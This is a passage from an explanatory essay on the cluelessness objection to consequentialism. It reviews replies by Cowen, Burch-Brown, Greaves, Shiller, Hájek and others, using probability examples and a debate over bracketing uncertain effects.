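Cowen also warns that knowing which goals are important doesn't tell us how to reach them. He compares our political views to bets on a slightly crooked roulette wheel that lands on two too often. A bettor should choose two but expect to lose most of the time, and shouldn't be arrogant towards people who bet on other numbers. Cowen thinks the rule of law makes the epistemic problem somewhat less severe, because it limits how much harm one madman can do, so it matters less exactly who is born. He therefore thinks small benefits deserve more weight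 in a democracy than in a dictatorship.

This result is odd, because a broken leg hurts just as much under a dictator. Consequentialists who accept expected value and think that the unforeseeable effects average zero have no reason to downgrade small benefits, so Cowen seems to concede more to Lenman than these consequentialists need to.

Cowen claims that some benefits are large enough to matter even though the unforeseeable effects don't cancel out. Greaves reads him as claiming that these effects do cancel out, at least for "big" actions, and objects that they almost never do. But Cowen explicitly denies that we can count on even most of them to cancel out.

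Joanna Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, raises the better objection that larger acts may have correspondingly larger hidden consequences. Suppose that stopping the bomber saves a million people and its unforeseeable effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 100 million lives. The benefit is then a hundredth of the standard deviation, as in the earlier illustration of a single small act, so the chance that stopping the bomber turns out better is again only about 50.4 per cent.

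Cowen could reply that hidden effects don't keep growing with the size of the act. If helping an old lady is enough to change who will be alive in five hundred years, stopping a bomb can't change it much more thoroughly. But the destruction of Manhattan would affect wars, governments and economies in ways that a few seconds' delay in the street probably wouldn't, so Burch-Brown's worry seems fair. It is a problem for anyone who relies on large benefits to stand out from the uncertainty, but not for someone who only compares expected values, since stopping the bomber still saves a million people in expectation.

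### Patterns of action

Burch-Brown responds by looking at patterns of action instead of single acts, and argues on statistical grounds that Lenman is too pessimistic. On this view, we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, and so good reason to follow strategies based on them.

For example, a fair die averages 3.5 per throw, and a slightly loaded one might average 3.6. If you throw each die once, you can't confidently predict which will show the higher number. But after 10,000 throws of each, the loaded die will almost certainly have the higher total, because its expected lead is 1,000 points and the standard deviation of the difference is only about 240.

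Two results in probability theory explain this. According to the law of large numbers, the average of independent trials tends to approach the underlying average as the number of trials grows. According to the central limit theorem, the total of many independent influences usually has a distribution close to a bell curve, which lets us calculate how likely the total is to fall far from its average. Similarly, we can safely predict that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though nobody can forecast its weather on a particular day two years from now.

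The earlier calculation about repeating a small good act works in the same way. With the same invented figures, N independent acts have a foreseeable benefit of N, while the standard deviation of their unforeseeable effects is 100 × √N, which grows more slowly:

| Number of acts | Foreseeable benefit | Standard deviation | Chance of doing net good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 50.4% |
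| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 84% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 98% |

This gives a statistical basis to Mill's remark that the effects of a class of actions are easier to predict than those of a single act. Burch-Brown also uses "strategy" broadly, to include rules, direct attempts to maximize expected utility and the development of character traits. You need not follow a strategy consciously or for the sake of good consequences. If you are affectionate to a friend, you do it out of love, but a consequentialist can still recommend it as a good way to live. So a consequentialist can accept much of what Lenman likes about an ethics of character.

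How reassuring the table is depends on the numbers assumed. A standard deviation of 100 is low if one act can change who lives and dies for centuries. If the standard deviation were a million times the foreseeable benefit, reaching 84 per cent would take a trillion acts. Everyone now alive, doing one such act a day, would need about four months.

Lenman would dispute the assumption that the unforeseeable effects average zero, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the hidden effects of each act average −2 instead, perhaps because the acts all increase the population and a larger population is bad for the future. Then each act does 1 − 2 = −1 on average, and the chance that 10,000 of them do net good is 16 per cent. After 40,000 it is about 2 per cent. Repeating a strategy makes its average effect dominate, so repetition makes net good more likely only if that average is positive.

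He would also have reason to dispute independence, because all these acts affect the same history. It isn't obvious which way this changes the result. If a hidden tendency runs through all the acts but we don't know its direction, repeating them won't cancel it out. But if one act already replaces most of the future population with different people, the next act may only replace them again, and the standard deviation could stop growing. If it stayed at 100, even 1,000 acts would almost certainly do net good. If it stayed at a million, 40,000 acts would have only about a 52 per cent chance of doing so.

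Burch-Brown acknowledges that the law of large numbers applies only where it makes sense to reason as if events had an underlying probability distribution. One proposal is that this happens when the small influences on an outcome are numerous and independent, or when their connections tend to cancel out, but Burch-Brown admits that it is difficult to specify exactly when this is so. We have long records to check for dice and the climate, but none for the effects of kindness over two thousand years. Statistics can therefore support claims about a strategy's average effects over the periods we have observed, but extending those claims to the far future needs some other justification.

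### Scepticism and a return to the objection

Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Metaphysical realists believe that the world exists independently of what we think about it, so we could be wrong about nearly everything, for example because an evil demon is deceiving us. Few people reject realism for that reason, and Dorsey argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles realists. As Shiller summarizes the idea, we can treat possible unforeseen effects as we treat such sceptical scenarios because we lack evidence about long-term consequences. This works well for any particular story, such as one in which helping an old lady leads to a dictatorship, but we have good evidence that our acts will have massive effects of some kind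 and no evidence that there is a demon. Lenman could also say that a moral theory, unlike realism, is supposed to tell us what to do. Chappell replies that we have to settle what fundamentally matters before we can ask whether we can reliably track it. If so, cluelessness may be very bad news for us without being evidence that consequentialism is false.

Samuel Elgin revived the objection in 2015 in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences*. Elgin attacks Kagan's assumption that unforeseen good and bad consequences roughly balance out, so that we can largely disregard them. Elgin imagines two acts, A and B, and gives A a foreseeable advantage of 10 utiles, or units of well-being. Each act also has unforeseen consequences, which are equally likely to be good or bad. If each act has 1,000 of them, B has a more than 40 per cent chance of turning out better, and that chance approaches 50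 per cent as their number grows. Elgin concludes that acting on foreseeable consequences is barely more reliable than acting at random.

This is a good argument against the view that the act with the best foreseeable consequences will usually turn out best. But A's expected advantage is still 10 utiles, however many unforeseen consequences there are, so someone who chose between A and B at random would lose 5 utiles on average. The 40 per cent figure fits a model in which each unforeseen consequence is worth one utile either way. In that model, if one person always chose A and another always chose B in 100 independent choices like this, the first would have an almost 99 per cent chance of doing better. Elgin's calculation also gives every unforeseen consequence an even chance of being good, which is the kind of assumption Lenman rejects. Without it, Elgin couldn't calculate the 40 per cent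 chance, and a consequentialist couldn't calculate the expected advantage of 10.

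## Replies from 2016 to 2026: symmetry, chance and living with ignorance

In a 2016 paper, Greaves gave a detailed defence of treating unforeseen effects as equally likely to be good or bad, but also described a kind of ignorance that this assumption can't deal with.

### Cancelling out on average

Greaves begins by conceding that an act's unforeseeable effects almost never cancel out in fact. If there are n effects, and each independently adds 1 to the value of the world or subtracts 1, with equal probability, their running total is a random walk. Its average distance from zero is about 0.8 × √n, or 80 for 10,000 effects and 800 for a million.

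Greaves concludes that we are never justified in being much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will actually turn out better than another. She thereby grants most of what Lenman says about objective consequentialism. Cowen's asteroid example suggests that her conclusion is slightly exaggerated. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the world would end just after a rescue, we could be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent confident that the rescue was for the best.

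Expected value is different, because each story about the distant effects of an ordinary act has an opposite. Perhaps helping the old lady across the road leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century and walking past her doesn't, or perhaps it is the other way round. Whatever makes one story plausible makes the other just as plausible, so we should give them the same probability, q. If the dictator would do harm D, the two stories together change the expected value of helping, compared with walking past, by −q × D + q × D = 0.

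This works whatever the value of q, so nobody has to estimate it. Feldman argued in 2006 that we know even less about expected values than about actual results, because we would first have to work out the expected value of each act. Greaves replies that we need only the difference between the acts' expected values, and the mirror-image stories cancel out when we calculate it.

The argument needs only the restricted principle of indifference mentioned earlier. Greaves argues that the failure of the general principle is no reason to doubt the restricted one, because almost any true principle is a special case of some false one. Greaves adds that medicine relies on similar reasoning. The probability that you are ill after a positive test depends partly on the probability before the test, and statisticians usually start from a "flat" distribution that favours no hypothesis. Someone who refused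 to make any such assumption would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restricted principle exactly, but thinks we can still recognize cases where it applies, such as the old lady's.

### Bednets and complex cluelessness

Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Complex cluelessness about two acts arises when three conditions hold:

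1. We have some reasons to think that the indirect effects of the first act would tend to be substantially better.
2. We have some reasons to think that the indirect effects of the second act would tend to be substantially better.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators ranked it highly because of the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving a child also adds a person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and that person may have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be bad for the world and that it would be good. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that when foreigners pay for health services,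 governments feel less pressure to provide them.

The case for thinking the world overpopulated and the case for thinking it underpopulated aren't symmetrical, so even a broad principle of indifference doesn't require us to give each side a probability of one half.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving a child is worth 1 and that the effects on population are worth either +5 or −5. If the probability that they are good is r, the expected value of saving the child is 1 + 5r − 5(1 − r) = 10r − 4, which is positive only if r is above 0.4. If we know only from the evidence that r is between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected value is between −1 and 3, and we can't say whether the donation does good.

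Greaves represents this state of mind by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. If the functions disagree about which act has the higher expected value, it may be indeterminate which act is permissible. Greaves prefers this to saying that both acts are permissible, which would make the donor's problem the same as that of Buridan's ass, the animal in the fable that starves between two equal piles of hay. Many people feel uneasy about tossing a coin to decide whether to save a child, though they would happily toss one to choose between the piles.

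The bednet example may also revive Lenman's conclusion. If uncertainty about population stops us from knowing whether saving a child has positive expected value, it seems it could also stop us from knowing whether killing a child has negative expected value. Murder also causes grief and fear, but these might be small compared with the effects on population. So a subjective consequentialist can't dismiss Hitler's case just by appealing to mirror images.

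One response is that a rational person settles on some probability by judgement and acts on it. Greaves thinks this may be correct in the end. She points out that choosing a job, deciding whether to have children and even giving up caffeine also satisfy the three conditions, and most of us make such decisions without feeling paralysed. That is some reassurance about making a judgement with incomplete evidence, but we still don't know which judgement to make, and two reasonable people with the same evidence could reach opposite verdicts about bednets.

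### Is helping the old lady really simple?

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply to Greaves, argues that simple cases turn out to be complex on closer inspection. The old lady might tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger. Children who hear such stories might grow up more charitable, and some might join effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money. Their donations would then raise all the questions that bednets raise.

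This story has no exact mirror image, because a stranger who walked past would not give her an inspiring story to tell her grandchildren. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that helping her eventually leads to one more child being saved. With the numbers above, the expected value of that possibility lies between −0.0001 and 0.0003 of a life. If a life saved means sixty more years, 0.0001 of a life is about two days, which is worth more than help across a road. If the chance is one in a billion, the same calculation gives about two seconds, which is probably worth less than the help.

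The reply seems right that very few acts are simple in every respect, but we can still separate the effects of a single act. Helping the old lady has some effects through her grandchildren's characters and others through the timing of strangers' conceptions. The mirror-image argument still covers the second group, which Lenman mostly relied on. A critic who appeals to effects through the grandchildren instead needs separate evidence for different kinds of act that such effects are large enough to matter.

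### Fading by chance

Moore and Smart's hope that effects fade has also returned. Shiller, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2021, argues that effects would fade quickly if the world contained enough real chance. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a pack and then shuffle it fairly, your choice makes no difference to the chance of drawing any particular card. Similarly, although Hitler himself could not have existed without Angie, sparing her may have left the probability of someone *like* Hitler almost unchanged if chance had enough influence on history in the centuries between them.

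Shiller illustrates this with two coins. One lands heads 98 per cent of the time and the other lands tails 98 per cent of the time. You make a hundred tosses, starting with either coin. Whenever a coin lands the way it is biased, you toss it again, and otherwise you switch to the other coin.

The last toss matches the bias of the first coin if the number of surprises, including any on the last toss, is even. The probability of that is ½ + ½ × 0.96<sup>100</sup>, or about 50.8 per cent. So the final toss lands heads about 50.8 per cent of the time if you start with the heads coin, and 49.2 per cent if you start with the tails coin. The choice of coin changes the probability of heads by about 0.017. (Shiller's preprint gives a figure of less than 0.01, which is slightly too low.) After 1,000 tosses the difference would be about 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>.

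The argument about history has the same structure. Any act rules out some futures and leaves others open. Shiller thinks the links between a routine act and the distant future are so complicated that the futures left open are like a random sample of all the futures that were possible before it. Large random samples from the same population resemble each other, so two routine acts should leave almost the same spread of good and bad futures.

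There have to be far more possible futures than importantly different ways things could go. Shiller assumes that at most a few quintillion people will ever live. Scoring every second of each life from −2,000 to 2,000 gives about 10<sup>31</sup> possible totals for a population of a quintillion. But a pack of cards has about 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders. If a fair shuffle could produce any of them, and each led to a different future, there would be about 10<sup>36</sup> futures for every possible total.

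Shiller's argument requires chance that belongs to the basic laws of nature, so it doesn't apply if determinism is true. A coin toss doesn't count if it is unpredictable only because we don't know the forces involved. Shiller says it remains unclear whether any events are truly a matter of chance, but that the possibility is plausible enough to take seriously.

The argument also requires that no bias lasts. The coins lose their influence because each toss can reverse the effect of earlier ones. Human extinction can't be reversed, so an act that made it slightly more likely would have an effect that didn't fade. Shiller accepts that some special acts have lasting effects and claims only that routine ones don't tend to. It is reasonable to guess that this is true of helping an old lady across the road, but much less safe to guess that it is true of Cowen's bomb in Manhattan.

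A tiny shift in probability could matter if the stakes are large enough. Shiller treats a shift of 10<sup>−20</sup> in the chance of a genocide as too small to count. But if 10<sup>18</sup> lives were at stake, that shift would be worth 0.01 of a life (10<sup>−20</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup>), or more than 200 days on the figures used above. If 10<sup>30</sup> lives were at stake, it would be worth ten billion lives.

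Shiller has a better answer than calling such shifts negligible, because random sampling would make the difference in expected value much smaller than this. The average of a random sample typically differs from the population's average by the spread of the values divided by the square root of the sample's size. For 10<sup>67</sup> futures whose values vary by about a quintillion lives, this is 10<sup>18</sup> ÷ √10<sup>67</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> of a life, and one pack of cards is only a small part of the chance in the world. A small leftover bias, like the 0.017 in the coin example, could still cause trouble, because it doesn't shrink as the number of futures grows. Nobody can measure such a bias for ordinary acts. A consequentialist who can't rule it out has to say that it is as likely to be good as bad, and so still needs indifference.

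### Chances instead of outcomes

Hájek cites Shiller in support of stating consequentialism in terms of chances. Even if there is no fact about what would have happened if you had gone to the pub, there can be a definite chance of a later tyrant *given* that you go. On this version, the right act is the one with the highest expected value, calculated from the objective chances rather than the agent's beliefs.

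Chances also help with a problem Hájek calls clumsiness. Suppose God told you that reaching the pub at one particular millisecond would lead to a world of Buddhas and Einsteins, and reaching it a millisecond later to a world of Hitlers and Stalins. You would no longer be clueless, but you couldn't use the information, because nobody can time their arrival so precisely. But the chances of these outcomes hardly depend on the millisecond at which you arrive.

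Hájek thinks we can often know which act has the better chances without knowing any of the numbers. He compares this to a Galton board, on which balls fall through rows of pegs and collect in a bell-shaped heap. Nobody can predict where a single ball will land, but if you release all the balls further to the left, the heap moves to the left. Hájek says we can likewise be almost certain that serial killing has a worse spread of possible consequences than giving to Oxfam.

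The conclusion is hard to deny, but the comparison assumes that the pegs don't push the heap back the other way. Someone who is unsure whether saving lives has good effects on population is unsure whether this assumption holds. Hájek admits that many cases are harder than his example.

Hájek also doubts that Greaves can use indifference even in simple cases. Your probability for an extra dictator in the 22nd century might be very vague whether you help the old lady or go to the pub. The expected values of the two acts would then be wide, overlapping ranges, and neither act would be determinately better. Hájek thinks "indeterminacy" describes this better than "cluelessness", since there is no answer that you have failed to find.

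But two vague probabilities can have a precise difference. Suppose each could be anything from 1 to 40 per cent. If every reasonable way of making the first precise gives the second the same value, the difference is always zero and the dictator doesn't affect the comparison. The dictator makes the comparison indeterminate only if we may combine 1 per cent for one act with 40 per cent for the other. Greaves would ask what reason there is to do that, and in the case of the old lady there doesn't seem to be one.

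### Setting effects aside

For complex cases, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose that we "bracket" the effects we are clueless about and decide by the rest. Cowen needed this sort of rule for the asteroid scenario to decide the matter. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, an informal companion piece, Clifton illustrates the rule with a choice between giving to the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. We are clueless about the total effects of both gifts. But if we consider only the children directly affected, preventing malaria is clearly better, and Clifton thinks our cluelessness about everyone else shouldn't override that reason to choose it.

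There are two ways to do the bracketing. "Bottom-up" bracketing considers people one at a time, ignores everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the benefits to the others. "Top-down" bracketing looks for the largest groups whose *combined* welfare we can compare, and prefers an option if it is better for all of those groups. The two methods disagree in the following case, where nobody has any idea how likely the event is:

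| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A, event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, event doesn't happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, event doesn't happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is better off with A whatever happens. For each of the other two, the better option depends on the unknown probability. Bottom-up bracketing therefore counts only person 1 and favors A, although B is certain to produce 9 more units of welfare in total. Top-down bracketing compares the totals for all three people and favors B, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer it.

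Impartial Partially's pseudonymous essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (August 2026) defends A. It argues that our reasons to help come from individuals, and that person 1 is the only one who could definitely complain about our choice. To show that totals can hide what matters, it borrows a case from Kagan with infinitely many people, one at each whole-number level of welfare. If everyone gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at each level, so the overall pattern doesn't show the gain.

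That example shows that we sometimes need to compare people one by one, but not that we should accept a certain loss of 9 units among three people. Andreas Mogensen, a judge of the competition for which the essay was written, raised another difficulty, which Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results*. Suppose we call whoever would get 20 units under B "Twiggy". Option A is then certain to be worse for Twiggy, so the complaints depend on how we pick people out. The essay shared second place among 76 entries, but the judges said that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

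Lenman's point about identity makes both versions harder to use. A donation changes which people are born over the following centuries. If existing with a good life counts as a benefit, giving benefits huge numbers of future people while not giving benefits huge numbers of others, and we are again clueless about the balance. Clifton suggests that bracketing regions of space and time might work better than bracketing persons, but concedes that regions don't seem to matter morally. Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, though Clifton doesn't think this is fatal.

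Bracketing also brings consequentialists closer to Lenman, who said agents should be concerned with the visible consequences of their acts. Clifton acknowledges that bracketing is a different theory from maximizing expected total welfare, not a shortcut for doing so, which means that someone who adopts it because of cluelessness has conceded that the original theory couldn't guide them.

### True but impossible to follow

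A consequentialist could also give up the claim that the theory can guide action and say, with Chappell, that our ignorance is bad luck rather than a flaw in the theory. In chess, the moves that would beat Karpov are the winning moves even if nobody in the room can find them.

Joe Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, discusses a response he calls under-explored, in which consequentialists accept that we are ignorant of the moral status of most acts but deny that this counts against the theory. An objective consequentialist would then reject step 8 of the argument about Hitler and admit that it is nearly impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly, but could still say, in Smart's terms, that his acts were irrational and his motives were terrible. Slater doesn't expect this to satisfy many people, but thinks we may learn something from our dissatisfaction about what we demand from a moral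 theory.

This response suits objective consequentialism better than the subjective version. An objective consequentialist can say that there is a right answer we don't know. A subjective consequentialist can't say this if an act's expected value is indeterminate, because then there is no right answer.

Accepting ignorance also makes it harder to argue for the theory. Silva, in *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*, points out that we normally use our beliefs about which acts are right to work out which moral theory is correct. If objective consequentialism implies that we can't know which acts are right, confidence in it is harder to justify.

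Slater's other suggestion, to consider "closed scenarios" in which an act can't have massive further effects, may help here. Suppose three people are the last living things in the universe, and their planet will explode in an hour. If one of them has a spare painkiller and another is in pain, a consequentialist can know that sharing it is right. Such cases are very unlike our own, but they let us compare the theory's verdicts with our moral judgements.

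The comparison won't always favour consequentialism. Suppose two of the survivors could make their last hour much more pleasant by painlessly killing the third, and they would gain more than the third would lose. A consequentialist who counts only well-being has to say that the killing is right, and can't claim not to know the consequences in this case.
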